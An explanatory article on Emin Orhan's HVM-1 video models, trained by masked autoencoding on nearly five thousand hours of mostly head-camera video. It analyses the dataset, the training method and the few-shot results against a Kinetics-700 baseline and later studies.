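# HVM-1: Emin Orhan's video models trained on human-like video

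## The question behind HVM-1 and the video it learned from

HVM-1, short for Human-like Video Models, is a pair of neural networks that Emin Orhan released in July 2024. Each has 633 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Both learned from the same 4,971 hours of unlabeled video, most of it from head-mounted cameras that people wore while they cooked, worked, walked about or played. One model, also called HVM-1, uses frames of 224×224 pixels, and the other, HVM-1@448, uses frames of 448×448. For comparison, Orhan (2024, *HVM-1*) trained a third model of the same size on 1,330 hours of short YouTube clips.

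HVM-1 grew out of Orhan's work at New York University with the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake. In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), Orhan, Gupta and Lake trained image models on SAYCam, a set of head-camera recordings of three young children. In *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024), Orhan, Wang and colleagues trained models on short stretches of video instead of still frames. HVM-1 uses the same method as the 2024 paper, but with nearly five thousand hours of video from many sources instead of a few hundred hours from at most three children. Orhan has since turned to neuroscience and lists this research as earlier work on a personal web page.

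### The data gap and the nature-nurture question

Orhan takes the term "data gap" from Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford. It refers to the difference between the data models learn from and the data people learn from. Developers commonly train language models on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), while a person picks up language from about 100 million at most. Vision models learn from millions of still images off the internet, while a person learns to see from a few years of one continuous first-person stream. The data differ in both amount and kind, and HVM-1 is mainly an attempt to close the gap in kind.

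Orhan gives two reasons for training models on human-like video. One concerns machines. It is unclear how much current algorithms owe their success to training data that differs from what people see. Grauman, Westbury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ego4D* that people frame internet photos on purpose, whereas footage from an always-on wearable camera has odd viewpoints, motion blur and dull parts that nobody has cut. An algorithm might do well on photographs because the photographer has already chosen and framed the subject. Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) note in *The BabyView dataset* that models trained on children's head-camera video perform well below models trained on curated images. They can't say whether this is due to the amount and quality of the video or to the difficulty of learning from everyday input. A much larger collection of everyday video should help to separate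 the two explanations.

The other reason is an old dispute in psychology over how much of infants' early knowledge comes from generic learning and how much is innate. At three or four months, for example, infants can already tell dogs from birds. When Digital Trends asked about the 2020 study, Orhan raised the question of whether a generic algorithm can learn categories like tables, chairs, cats and cars from what a child sees, or whether that takes innate knowledge.

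In machine learning, the innate part is called inductive bias, an assumption built into a learner before it sees any data. Orhan and Lake (2024) studied the same question with larger models in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*. In the paper's 2023 preprint, they trace the dispute to Locke and Leibniz. They also cite two modern psychologists, Elizabeth Spelke for the view that children start out with biases about objects, agents and space, and Jeffrey Elman for the view that rich experience might make such biases unnecessary.

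The algorithms in this research also have built-in assumptions. Their architecture, the vision transformer, builds large patterns out of smaller ones and treats a pattern much the same wherever it appears in the image. Orhan and Lake call these biases very generic, and they are far from a built-in idea of what an object is. This is why the phrase is "without strong inductive biases" rather than "without any".

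Children get few labels, so training the models on labelled video would invalidate the test. The models instead learn by self-supervised pretraining, in which they predict one part of the unlabelled data from another. In the 2020 study, the models learned to identify which stretch of a few minutes a given frame came from. HVM-1 learns to fill in the hidden parts of a short clip.

If a generic algorithm learns to recognise actions or objects from human-like video, then that ability doesn't require a strong innate bias, at least for a learner of that sort. This wouldn't show that children learn it the same way, and the stated aim of the 2020 paper was to measure what is learnable in principle. A failure would be less informative, because the algorithm might be poor or the video too scarce. Even a success is relevant to children only to the extent that the video resembles what they see.

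### The 4,971 hours

The collection combines six existing datasets. Orhan first assembled it for an earlier paper, *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (2023), which used it to estimate how much video a model would need to match people at recognising objects.

| Dataset | Hours | Share | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego4D | about 3,670 | 74% | Daily activities of more than 900 camera wearers |
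| AVA | 636 | 13% | 430 films and television videos |
| SAYCam | 498 | 10% | Three children between 6 and 32 months old |
| Epic-Kitchens | 80 | 2% | People cooking and cleaning up in their own kitchens |
| KrishnaCam | 70 | 1% | One graduate student's daily life |
| UT Ego | about 17 | under 1% | Four recordings of 3 to 5 hours each |

(The figure for UT Ego is what the other five leave over from the total. For Epic-Kitchens, *Scaling Egocentric Vision* (2018) gives 55 hours from 32 people, so Orhan's 80 must reflect a different release or a different count.)

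Orhan calls this video human-like for two reasons. It is mostly egocentric, showing ordinary activities from the point of view of the person doing them, and it is continuous, with recordings that last from tens of minutes to hours.

The whole collection would take about 207 days to play without a break. At 12 waking hours a day, it amounts to some 414 days, or a little over a year, of visual experience. The video from child S, the SAYCam child whose recordings Orhan and colleagues used most, comes to 16 days, also at 12 hours a day. Orhan compares the HVM-1 total with the 10 to 20 years a person takes to mature and finds it about ten times too small. Even a child of four or five, an age at which children already beat capable vision models in some recognition tests, has had roughly four times as much visual experience as the collection provides.

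In 2024 Orhan knew of no human-like video dataset larger than HVM-1's. The dataset gathered for *DreamDojo*, a model for training robots, is now larger, at least for first-person footage, at 44,000 hours.

### How well the label fits

Ego4D makes up three quarters of the data, so whether the "human-like" label fits depends mostly on it. It does well on viewpoint, because participants wore the cameras. Grauman and colleagues count 931 wearers (Orhan has 923) in 74 places across nine countries, and the great majority of the footage is unscripted. The more active parts of life are overrepresented, because batteries don't last a whole day and people tended to film when they were doing something. The pandemic also led to a lot of footage of cooking, cleaning and crafts. At five sites, the organisers asked some participants to do social activities such as games.

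The case for continuity is weaker. Ego4D's participants wore the camera for one to ten hours at a time, but a typical raw clip lasts eight minutes, which is short of "tens of minutes". Orhan then cut the whole collection into about 104,000 segments averaging 2.9 minutes so that it would load efficiently. The models take in only about 4.3 seconds at once, so, as Orhan says, they can't capture patterns that unfold over a longer time. The length of the recordings can still matter, but only because their clips repeatedly show the same things, such as the same kitchen and the same pair of hands.

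AVA hardly fits the description of human-like video. Gu, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *AVA*, made the dataset for research on recognising actions. They searched YouTube for the names of top actors, kept film and television videos longer than half an hour, and labelled 15 minutes of each. Orhan used the whole videos, which average about an hour and a half. Films mostly show people from the outside and cut from one shot to the next, so the videos are long but not continuous. Gu and colleagues warn that film has its own grammar of juxtaposed shots and that the action in it doesn't match the true distribution of human activity. People do watch films, but AVA makes up about an eighth of the training video, and presumably few infants spend that much of their waking time watching them.

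Only SAYCam shows a child's view, and it supplies a tenth of the hours. Sullivan, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *SAYCam*, aimed for two recordings a week, most of them 60 to 80 minutes long, until the children were two or two and a half. The three families were not a cross-section of anything: each mother was a psychologist, and no child had a sibling during the recordings. When a child kept refusing the camera, the family used it as an ordinary one, so even here some of the footage is third-person. (Counts of the hours differ. Orhan's 2024 papers with Lake give SAYCam 472 hours, with 194 from child S, where the 2020 paper has 221.)

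The remaining nine tenths come overwhelmingly from adults and film crews. Long and colleagues cite research showing that an infant's view differs dramatically from an adult's, and that it changes as the child starts to move around and handle things. This matters a good deal for Orhan's question about children, because "human-like" here mostly means like what an adult sees. It matters little for the question about machines, since head-camera video of adults is also very unlike a collection of internet photographs. Orhan adds that the models get only vision, while people also hear, touch and move, and their movements shape what they see.

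The footage also pools recordings from more than 900 people, with four hours each from hundreds of them, so it doesn't match any one person's experience. In *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to datasets of children in general. They recorded 17 infants at home for 12 to 14 hours a day, using cameras placed around the rooms, and argue that combining short recordings from many households may produce an average experience that no child actually has. Their evidence so far concerns the words children hear, not what they see.

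Orhan had considered the problem in 2023 and thought it minor because models trained on equal amounts of SAYCam and Ego4D perform very similarly. Orhan and Lake scored these models on nine tests, as a percentage of the score of a strong model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A model trained on 200 hours of Ego4D, which would include video from about fifty adults, scored 65.6%. Models each trained on one child's SAYCam video scored between 64.5% and 69.7%.

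This is only partly reassuring. Training on 200 hours of YouTube clips gave 74.5% on the same tests, with standard errors of around seven points. If such different video gives such a close score, the tests would probably not detect the difference between one child's surroundings and a mixture of fifty people's. Orhan is more guarded in the HVM-1 paper and calls the consequences of the mismatch "unclear".

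### Kinetics-700, the comparison set

The YouTube clips come from Kinetics-700, a dataset researchers use to train and test models on human actions. It covers 700 actions, including playing poker, polishing furniture and ironing hair.

| | HVM-1 data | Kinetics-700 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 4,971 | 1,330 |
| Files | about 104,000 | about 536,000 |
| Average length of a file | 2.9 minutes, cut from longer recordings | 8.9 seconds |
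| Source | Six research datasets, mostly head-camera video | YouTube |
| Variety | Everyday life, with long stretches in one place | 700 actions; within an action, every clip is from a different video |

The Kinetics clips are hand-picked. *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset* (Smaira, Carreira and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team added clips for the rarer actions. They searched YouTube in four languages, had people vote on whether each candidate clip showed the action, and removed duplicates. For "closing door", about 6% of the candidates got enough votes. Clips selected this way may be unusual. Gu and colleagues remark that a door opening that somebody has tagged as such on YouTube is probably not a typical one.

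People also selected the HVM-1 data, which Orhan calls "curated". The Ego4D organisers consulted a US government survey of how people spend their time and recruited participants whose lives would cover a range of those activities. Some teams sought out bakers, carpenters and mechanics because their work is visually interesting. The comparison is therefore between two selected sets of video that differ in viewpoint, continuity and variety, and one has nearly four times as many hours as the other. A difference in accuracy between the resulting models can't be attributed to any one of these differences alone.

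## How the models learn from masked video

HVM-1's algorithm, the spatiotemporal masked autoencoder, hides most of a short clip and trains a neural network to reconstruct the hidden parts from the rest. He, Chen and colleagues developed the method for still images in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), and Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues extended it to video in *Masked Autoencoders As Spatiotemporal Learners* (2022).

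### One clip, step by step

Orhan samples the video at 3.75 frames per second and takes clips of 16 consecutive frames, each about 4.3 seconds long. At a resolution of 224×224 pixels, the algorithm divides each clip into blocks that are 2 frames deep and 14×14 pixels across. This gives 8 steps in time and a 16×16 grid in space, or 8×16×16 = 2,048 blocks.

A block contains 392 pixels, each with three colour values. The network converts these numbers into a vector and adds two learned vectors, one for the block's place in the frame and one for its place in time. Feichtenhofer and colleagues point out that nothing else in the method is specific to space and time, so the method suits Orhan's question about innate knowledge.

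The algorithm then removes 90% of the blocks at random. The encoder, a vision transformer with 633 million parameters, receives only the remaining 205 or so. A second and much smaller transformer, the decoder, takes the encoder's output along with placeholders for the missing blocks, and predicts the missing pixels. The training error is the average squared difference between the predictions and the real pixels:

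$$L = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2$$

Here $M$ is the set of hidden blocks (about 1,843 of them), $x_i$ holds the true pixel values of block $i$, and $\hat{x}_i$ holds the predicted ones. $L$ doesn't include visible blocks, so copying them doesn't reduce it. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make $L$ smaller. The tests use the encoder but not the decoder, which is only needed for this stage.

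The visible blocks come from before and after the hidden ones, so the task is closer to interpolation than to forecasting, which is much harder. When Feichtenhofer and colleagues completely hid seven of the eight time steps, accuracy on Kinetics-400, an earlier version of Kinetics-700, dropped from 84.4% to 75.4%.

Orhan and colleagues examined interpolation in the model they had trained on child S. They took clips from another SAYCam child, A, and hid the four middle frames, about one second of video. The model often filled the gap with plausible frames that weren't copies of the neighbouring ones. They judged this by eye and didn't score it.

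### Why heavy masking makes large models affordable

Much of the information in a clip survives when 90% of it is hidden, because neighbouring frames are so similar. In a clip where nothing moves, a random tenth of the blocks would still cover more than half of the scene. Feichtenhofer and colleagues found that hiding 90% worked best for video, compared with 75% for still images. Hiding 50% or 75% of a video gave worse results, even though the encoder then received more of the video.

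The encoder also processes only a tenth of the blocks. A transformer relates every block to every other block, and the work of relating them shrinks about a hundredfold. Other parts of the work shrink less, and the decoder still handles every position. Feichtenhofer and colleagues measured a 7.7-fold reduction in total computation on a 304-million-parameter model. Training time on 128 processors fell from 147.5 hours to 35.8 with no loss of accuracy, and would have fallen further if loading the video had not become the bottleneck.

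The saving matters even more at 448×448 pixels, where a clip has 8×32×32 = 8,192 blocks. Orhan hides 95% of them, which leaves about 410. The encoder therefore processes only twice as many blocks, even though the picture has four times as many pixels.

This made it practical for a single researcher to train large models. Orhan could make more than 160 passes through Kinetics-700 in about a week on four H100 graphics processors. The files in the human-like collection are longer, so Orhan drew 16 clips from each file in a batch for HVM-1 and 4 for HVM-1@448. All three models trained until the error levelled off, which took 55 passes for HVM-1, 96 for HVM-1@448 and 162 for the Kinetics model, though passes aren't equivalent across the datasets because the files vary so much in length.

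Masked autoencoders also suit this project because they work well with just random crops and mirror images. Many other self-supervised methods depend on heavy data augmentation, meaning artificial changes to the training images. Orhan avoids heavy augmentation because it makes the data less like what people see.

### What a 4.3-second window leaves out

The average Kinetics clip is about twice as long as the model's window. HVM-1 therefore never receives a longer continuous stretch of video than the Kinetics model does, even though the human-like recordings run for minutes or hours.

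If someone puts a pan on the stove, turns away to chop an onion, and turns back a minute later, the full recording shows that the pan is still there, but no single training clip does. The network keeps nothing from one clip to the next except the gradual changes that training makes to its parameters. Any difference in performance between HVM-1 and the Kinetics model is therefore very weak evidence about the value of long, unbroken experience.

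Later work has extended the window, though not by much. Zoran, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrent Video Masked Autoencoders*, built a model that processes frames one at a time and keeps a running summary of them. In training, it reconstructs a frame that comes up to about ten seconds later. Its accuracy at tracking objects through 80-frame videos declined more slowly than that of VideoMAE, a close relative of HVM-1's algorithm. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained on children's head-camera video, but with pairs of frames less than half a second apart. They name longer training sequences, better memory and tests of object permanence (knowing that a hidden object still exists) as next steps.

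A separate limitation comes from the squared error. Suppose a hidden block might show a hand on the left or on the right, with equal probability. Predicting either one risks a large error, so the safest prediction is the average, a faint hand in both places. In general, the prediction that minimises the expected squared error is the mean of all the possibilities:

$$\hat{x}_i = \mathbb{E}[x_i \mid \text{visible blocks}]$$

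This makes predictions blurry wherever the visible blocks don't determine what the hidden ones contain. Orhan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest training true generative models, such as diffusion models, on the same kind of video. Aw and colleagues report blurring in their model too. The blurring doesn't directly affect HVM-1's test scores, because the tests don't use the predicted pixels, but it makes the predictions a poor guide to what the model has learned about how events might unfold.

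### Tests with few labels

A pretrained encoder can't name anything, since it has never had a label. To test it, Orhan uses few-shot fine-tuning, which means further training on a small number of labelled examples per category. There are four tests:

| Test | What the model must recognise | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Something-Something-V2 (SSV2) | 174 actions performed on varied objects | 10 or 50 per action (about 2 or 9 hours of video) |
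| Kinetics-700 | 700 actions in YouTube clips | 10 or 50 per action (17 or 87 hours) |
| ImageNet | 1,000 kinds of object in photographs | 2% of the training set, or 25 to 26 per category |
| OOD ImageNet | Objects in ImageNet pictures altered in 17 ways, such as silhouettes, sketches and added noise | The same 2% of ImageNet |

OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data. Scores on the first three tests are top-5 accuracy, the share of test items whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses.

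Orhan gives two reasons for using so few labels. The model's abilities should come mainly from the unlabelled video, and children get few labels too. The abilities do come largely from the video. With 50 labelled examples per action but no pretraining, the same kind of network scores only 5.1% on SSV2, where chance is about 3%. Orhan also leaves out most of the augmentation and other techniques that engineers normally use to raise fine-tuning scores, to keep the data human-like, so the models could probably score higher.

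SSV2 is a better test than Kinetics of whether a model has learned about movement. The people in SSV2 videos were told to perform actions such as closing something, and they used many different objects, so recognizing the object helps little in identifying the action. In Kinetics, a single frame may be enough to identify the action, because a poker table suggests playing poker. Orhan and colleagues checked this with a model they had trained on separate frames from child S. It did much worse than the video model on SSV2, but better on Kinetics.

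Fine-tuning is an imperfect measure of what the model learned from video because it changes the whole network, although child S's models used a setting that changes the later layers more than the early ones. A good score shows that pretraining prepared the model well to learn the categories, but the model may not have been able to tell them apart before fine-tuning. When Orhan mapped how HVM-1@448 represents SSV2 clips before fine-tuning, clips of the same action did not form clear groups. Groups appeared after fine-tuning on ten examples per action and became clearer after fifty. Orhan and colleagues also doubt whether few-shot fine-tuning is a realistic enough model of how children learn, and would prefer to train on video paired with the language that children hear.

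The two ImageNet tests use still pictures, but the encoder takes video clips as input, so Orhan repeats each picture 16 times to make a clip. This is wasteful, but it avoids changing the network.

### Does predicting over time help with objects?

A model that reconstructs a cup over several frames of video has to account for how the cup turns, moves and passes behind a hand. Orhan and colleagues conjectured that this would lead to more accurate or more robust representations of objects than learning from still images would.

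HVM-1 allows a fairly direct test, because Orhan had already trained image models on the same 4,971 hours in 2023. The image models have the same encoder architecture and resolutions as HVM-1, but they learned from separate frames. The table also includes the earlier comparison on child S's 194 hours.

| Training video | Test | Video model | Image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,971 hours, 224×224 | ImageNet | 70.7% | 66.5% |
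| | OOD ImageNet | 35.6% | 33.8% |
| All 4,971 hours, 448×448 | ImageNet | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| | OOD ImageNet | 40.2% | 37.4% |
| Child S, 224×224 | ImageNet | 47% | 57% |
| | OOD ImageNet | 34% | 30% |

(With the same labels and no pretraining, a network scores 17.0% on ImageNet and 12.8% on OOD ImageNet.)

With data from child S alone, the image model was better on ordinary photographs and the video model was better on altered ones. The video model's lead was largest on silhouettes (12 points), sketches (9) and pictures in a changed artistic style (8). These alterations remove or replace an object's texture but keep its shape. Orhan and colleagues suggest that the image model relied more on texture, which is useful in ordinary photographs but misleading in altered ones.

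When trained on about 25 times as much video, the video model outperforms the image model on both tests. Its ImageNet score is 24 points higher than after training on child S's video, while the image model's is only about 10 points higher. The benefit of learning from clips may appear only with more video. But the larger collection is also far more varied, and the effects of variety and amount can't be separated by comparing the two studies.

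Orhan describes HVM-1's object representations as more robust as well as more accurate. The evidence for robustness is weaker than it was for the child S model. At 224×224 pixels, the video model's score on altered pictures is 50% of its score on ordinary ones, compared with 51% for the image model. At 448×448, the figures are 52% and 53%. This measure is crude, but it suggests that HVM-1 does better than the image model on altered pictures because it recognises objects better in general. That explanation fits the child S model less well, because it did better on altered pictures but worse on ordinary ones.

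Orhan calls the results only "suggestive" evidence for learning from video, because the image and video models differed in other ways. Their learning-rate schedules and batch sizes were slightly different. The image models had 80% of each picture hidden, while the video models had 90% or 95% of each video hidden. Orhan took these percentages from earlier work without tuning them for either kind of model.

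The image and video models differ in at least two other ways. The image models learned from one frame per second, about 17 million frames, while the video models could draw on nearly four times as many from the same recordings. The video models also receive each test picture as a clip of 16 identical frames, so they process 2,048 blocks per picture, while an image model processes 256 patches. Either difference might favour the video models. But a frozen clip is unlike anything a head camera normally records, which might hurt their performance.

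Other researchers have mostly found that image models do better on still pictures. Feichtenhofer and colleagues pretrained a masked autoencoder on video and then fine-tuned it on all of ImageNet, where it reached 83.7% or 84.1% accuracy, depending on the video. When pretrained on ImageNet's own photographs instead, the model reached 85.9%, but it had the advantage of being pretrained on the same kind of picture as the test. In *Self-supervised video pretraining yields robust and more human-aligned visual representations*, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2023) reached a conclusion closer to Orhan's, but they trained their video and image models on different datasets, as Orhan and colleagues note.

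Two newer studies used the same video for both image and video models. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (Shi, Cai and Stefanov, 2025) compared models trained on recordings from child S. On 26 categories from those recordings, an image model scored 72.8% and a video model 58.8%. On a set of toys filmed while they turned or moved, the image model was again far better at naming the toy (81.1% against 33.4%), but the video model was far better at naming the movement (60.4% against 30.4%).

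In *LeVJEPA*, Kuhn, Maes and colleagues (2026) also gave the two models equal amounts of computation and trained both on the same sample of Kinetics videos. The image model scored slightly higher on ImageNet (53.8% against 50.7%), and the video model scored far higher on SSV2 (30.4% against 16.9%). These scores count only the model's first guess, and the pretrained network stayed fixed during testing, so they aren't comparable with Orhan's. Equal computation is an unusually strict condition. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026), for example, keeps the data, the image encoder and the number of training updates the same, but not the computation, because the methods process different numbers of frames.

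These results don't necessarily contradict Orhan's. The image models in both studies used DINO or its successor DINOv2, which train a network to give matching outputs for different views of the same picture, while Orhan's image models were masked autoencoders, like HVM-1. The algorithm can matter more than the choice between images and video. When Kuhn and colleagues trained two video models with equal computation, their own method scored 61.0% on ImageNet and VideoMAEv2, which is closer to HVM-1's method, scored 53.4%. That 7.6-point gap is more than twice the gap between their image and video models.

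Video's advantage for recognising movement is also less certain when the data aren't matched. *Towards Data-Efficient Video Pre-training with Frozen Image Foundation Models* (2026) combines encoders trained on images with a separate module that handles time. With the image encoder DINOv3, this combination reached 66.9% on SSV2, against 62.7% with the video-trained encoder from Zoran and colleagues.

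HVM-1 therefore suggests that masked autoencoders given thousands of hours of mostly first-person video probably learn to recognize objects better from clips than from separate frames. It doesn't show that video is generally better than images for learning about objects, and even the narrower conclusion needs a comparison with matched training schedules and computation. Orhan left a more rigorous analysis to future work.

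## Comparison with models trained on short internet clips

Orhan writes that the HVM-1 models perform "competitively" against the model trained on Kinetics-700. These are the scores, in percent:

| Test | HVM-1@448 | HVM-1 | Kinetics model | No pretraining | Kinetics model's lead over HVM-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSV2, 10 examples per action | 41.7 | 41.8 | 45.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| SSV2, 50 examples | 70.5 | 67.7 | 70.4 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
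| Kinetics-700, 10 examples | 36.8 | 34.1 | 43.3 | 3.1 | 9.2 |
| Kinetics-700, 50 examples | 62.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 9.2 | 6.1 |
| ImageNet | 77.3 | 70.7 | 76.1 | 17.0 | 5.4 |
| OOD ImageNet | 40.2 | 35.6 | 41.0 | 12.8 | 5.4 |

At the same resolution of 224×224 pixels, the Kinetics model did better than HVM-1 on all six tests, though it was trained on about a quarter as much video. The gap is small compared with the benefit of pretraining. On SSV2 with 50 examples, pretraining on human-like video raised the score from 5.1% to 67.7%, and pretraining on Kinetics raised it to 70.4%. HVM-1 got 96% of the Kinetics model's improvement on this test, and between 77% and 92% on the other five.

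HVM-1 never outperformed the models trained on hand-picked clips, even though it was trained on almost four times as many hours of video. "Competitively" is therefore fair if it means that training on everyday video gives most of the benefit of training on hand-picked clips, but not that the two kinds of video are equally useful.

Orhan's claim of parity rests mainly on HVM-1@448. That model beat the Kinetics model by 1.2 points on ImageNet and by 0.1 on SSV2 with 50 examples per action, and fell 0.8 points short on two other tests. With ten examples per action, it was 3.4 points behind on SSV2 and 6.5 behind on Kinetics. HVM-1@448 compares worst on these last two tests, which supply the fewest labels and so depend most on what the model learned beforehand.

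Orhan trained each model once and gives no margins of error, so leads of 0.1 or 0.8 points mean little. The pattern at 224×224 pixels is more convincing because it holds on every test. But the same two models produced all six results, so a lucky training run could have helped the Kinetics model in all of them.

### What else could explain the scores

Orhan didn't train a Kinetics model at 448×448 pixels. The higher resolution raised the human-like model's scores by 2.7 to 6.6 points on five of the six tests, and a Kinetics model might well have gained as much. The near-tie with HVM-1@448 shows that higher resolution can make up for a less useful set of videos, not that the two sets are equally useful.

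The Kinetics model also has an advantage on the Kinetics tests because the test clips come from the same collection as its training video. Orhan expected its larger lead there for this reason. The labelled examples come from the Kinetics training set too, so the model had already learned from those clips without their labels. It may have a weaker advantage on ImageNet, since both collections consist of internet material that people framed on purpose and others sorted by category. Neither model has an obvious advantage of this kind on SSV2, where the gap is smallest.

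By contrast, a possible problem with the training settings may have put HVM-1 at a disadvantage. The learning rate controls how much each update changes the network, and engineers usually lower it towards the end of training so that the network can settle. Orhan cut it from 0.0001 to 0.00001 for the last 11 passes of both the Kinetics model and HVM-1@448. For HVM-1, the paper lists 41 passes at 0.0001 and then another 14 at 0.0001. This is probably a misprint, since there would be no reason to list two stages with the same rate. If it is accurate, HVM-1 missed a step that probably helped the other two models, and some of its deficit comes from that rather than from the video.

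The amount of training is a less likely explanation for HVM-1's worse results. HVM-1 made fewer passes through its data, but Orhan drew 16 clips from each file on every pass. If each pass used every file once, HVM-1 trained on about 92 million clips and the Kinetics model on about 87 million. The average stretch of human-like video would then have been used about 22 times, compared with about 78 for Kinetics. HVM-1 did worse despite having much more footage to draw clips from, perhaps because everyday footage, such as time spent in a kitchen, changes little from one minute to the next.

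Orhan has put the trained networks on Hugging Face under an open licence, including versions of the Kinetics model already fine-tuned for the tests. Other researchers could use them to check the scores, but no independent test appears to have been published. Settling the question of resolution would also require training the missing Kinetics model.

### The same number of hours

Orhan and colleagues had already run a better-controlled comparison in their 2024 paper on child S. They trained a model on 200 randomly chosen hours of Kinetics and compared it with the model trained on child S's 194 hours of video. Both had 633 million parameters and learned by the same method. The two models performed "comparably in all cases", that is, on both SSV2 and Kinetics, with either 10 or 50 examples per action.

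This is a surprisingly good result for the child's video. Two hundred hours of Kinetics contain about 80,000 separate clips, while child S's recordings show one small child's surroundings over about two years. The Kinetics model also had an advantage in half of the tests, which used the kind of video it was trained on.

The model trained on child S's video didn't fall behind, which suggests that the first-person view and the long, repetitive recordings don't explain why HVM-1 did. Child S's video is more purely human-like than the HVM-1 collection, which includes films and many short recordings. Perhaps variety matters more as the hours increase. A model trained on all 1,330 hours of Kinetics beat every other model in the study, whereas adding video from the other two SAYCam children more than doubled the hours but didn't improve on child S alone. Orhan and colleagues suspect that dark, low-quality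 clips from those two children were the cause, but they left the question open.

That is a lot to infer from one child and one random sample of Kinetics, and the results depend on how long the models train. Orhan wrote in the code repository *video models* that all the study's video models had been retrained by October 3, 2024, with larger batches and more passes, and that their scores had improved substantially. Retraining also changed two of the findings.

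In the paper's first version, the image model trained on child S beat the video model on Kinetics. The current version says only that, relative to the video model, the image model did much better on Kinetics than on SSV2. The image model also led on ImageNet before the retraining, 57% to 47%, but in the current version the video model is more accurate.

The image model classifies each frame of a clip separately and averages the predictions, so it doesn't use the order of the frames. Opening a drawer and closing it can produce the same frames in opposite orders, and the model can't distinguish the two. Order matters much less in Kinetics, where a single frame is often enough to identify the action.

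When frame order matters little, the model that recognises objects better has the advantage. Before the retraining, that was the image model, which probably explains why it did better on Kinetics despite having learned nothing about movement.

A Kinetics score therefore partly measures how well a model recognises objects and scenes. HVM-1 trails by about 3 points on SSV2, which depends most on movement, and by 5 to 9 points on the tests where objects and scenery matter more. A plausible explanation is that everyday video teaches a model nearly as much about actions as YouTube clips do, but less about the range of things in the world. The table can't confirm that explanation, because the home advantage would produce some of the same pattern.

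### Ten actions that toddlers understand

SSV2 includes some very simple actions. Orhan and colleagues chose ten that a child of two and a half should understand:

- opening, closing, holding, throwing or picking up something
- covering or hitting one thing with another
- pouring or spilling one thing into or onto another
- wiping something off something

They considered only general actions that involve at most two objects. They then checked Wordbank, a database of children's vocabulary, and kept an action only if more than half of children say its verb by 30 months.

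These ten actions were harder for the models than the other 164. With 50 examples per action, HVM-1@448 scored 65.1% on the ten and 70.8% on the rest, while child S's model scored 56% and 64%. One might expect the ten to be easier if learning from human-like video made a model's abilities resemble a child's.

Orhan's explanation is that the ten categories are broader and more abstract. "Opening something" covers doors, jars, books and bags, which look very different from one another. Many of the other categories describe one particular way of doing something. Orhan and colleagues list some that child S's model did well on, such as turning the camera left while filming (97%), lifting a surface until the object on it starts to slide (90%) and pulling both ends of something so that it stretches (87%). Few toddlers could describe these actions, but each involves a distinctive movement.

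The way SSV2 divides up actions may also contribute. It has separate categories for pouring something into something, pouring until it overflows, and trying to pour but missing. The first category is similar to several others, so a model that recognises pouring can still choose the wrong label. Accepting any of the model's five best guesses reduces this problem but may not remove it.

Orhan offers the explanation as a hypothesis. Researchers could test this by scoring the Kinetics model on the same ten actions. If they were harder for that model too, the categories would probably be the cause, not the training video. Showing the clips to children would also help, because a child who knows the word "pour" may still struggle to choose among 174 descriptions of a short video.

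### The Zero-shot World Model

Aw and colleagues revisited the comparison in 2026 with a different algorithm, the Zero-shot World Model. They trained it separately on three collections: 868 hours of BabyView, recorded by 34 children; about 670 hours of Kinetics-400; and about 7,000 hours of internet video and research datasets. They trained all three models for the same number of steps.

The algorithm is also a masked autoencoder, but it hides the video in a different way. HVM-1's algorithm hides blocks at random throughout a clip. The Zero-shot World Model takes two frames, 0.15 to 0.45 seconds apart, and receives the whole of the first frame $f_1$ but only a random 10% of the second. From these it predicts the full second frame:

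$$\hat{f}_2 = \Psi(f_1, f_2^{\text{masked}})$$

Training minimises the squared error, as in HVM-1. Suppose a hand moves a cup between the two frames. The first frame contains all the information the network needs about the cup's appearance. The visible patches of the second frame are too sparse to add much to this, but they indicate where the cup has gone. The network therefore learns to take appearance from the first frame and movement from the second.

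This lets Aw and colleagues test the model without labels. To track a point, they paint a white dot on it in the first frame and see where the dot appears in the prediction. To find an object's outline, they shift one patch of the object and see which other pixels the model moves with it. To judge depth, they use pictures from two side-by-side cameras, since nearer points shift more between the two pictures.

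The asymmetric masking is important for these tests. Aw and colleagues trained two other versions on BabyView, one with 90% of both frames hidden and one with 45% of both hidden. The 45% version receives as many patches in total as the standard one. The standard version ordered 94.2% of pairs of points correctly by depth (chance is 50%), compared with 71.8% for the 90% version and 73.8% for the 45% version. Accuracy at tracking points was 0.616 for the standard version, 0.542 for the 90% version and 0.482 for the 45% version.

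None of these scores can be compared with HVM-1's, because the tests use no labels and measure different abilities. Aw and colleagues say that their model doesn't address named categories. But one can compare how much each algorithm's performance drops when it learns from everyday video.

Aw and colleagues report that the model trained on BabyView keeps most of the performance of the models trained on Kinetics-400 and on the 7,000-hour mix. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well as the full BabyView model on most tests. The scores for BabyView and the mix, at two model sizes, show where the losses are:

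| Test | 170 million parameters: BabyView | 170 million: mix | 1 billion: BabyView | 1 billion: mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining objects (overlap with the true outline, 0 to 1) | 0.496 | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.610 |
| Predicting physical events, correct | 94% | 98% | 95% | 100% |
| Predicting physical events, closeness to the real outcome (0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The physical events are simple, such as a hand pushing one object into another. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting frame. This standard is lenient, so the closeness scores are more informative than accuracy.

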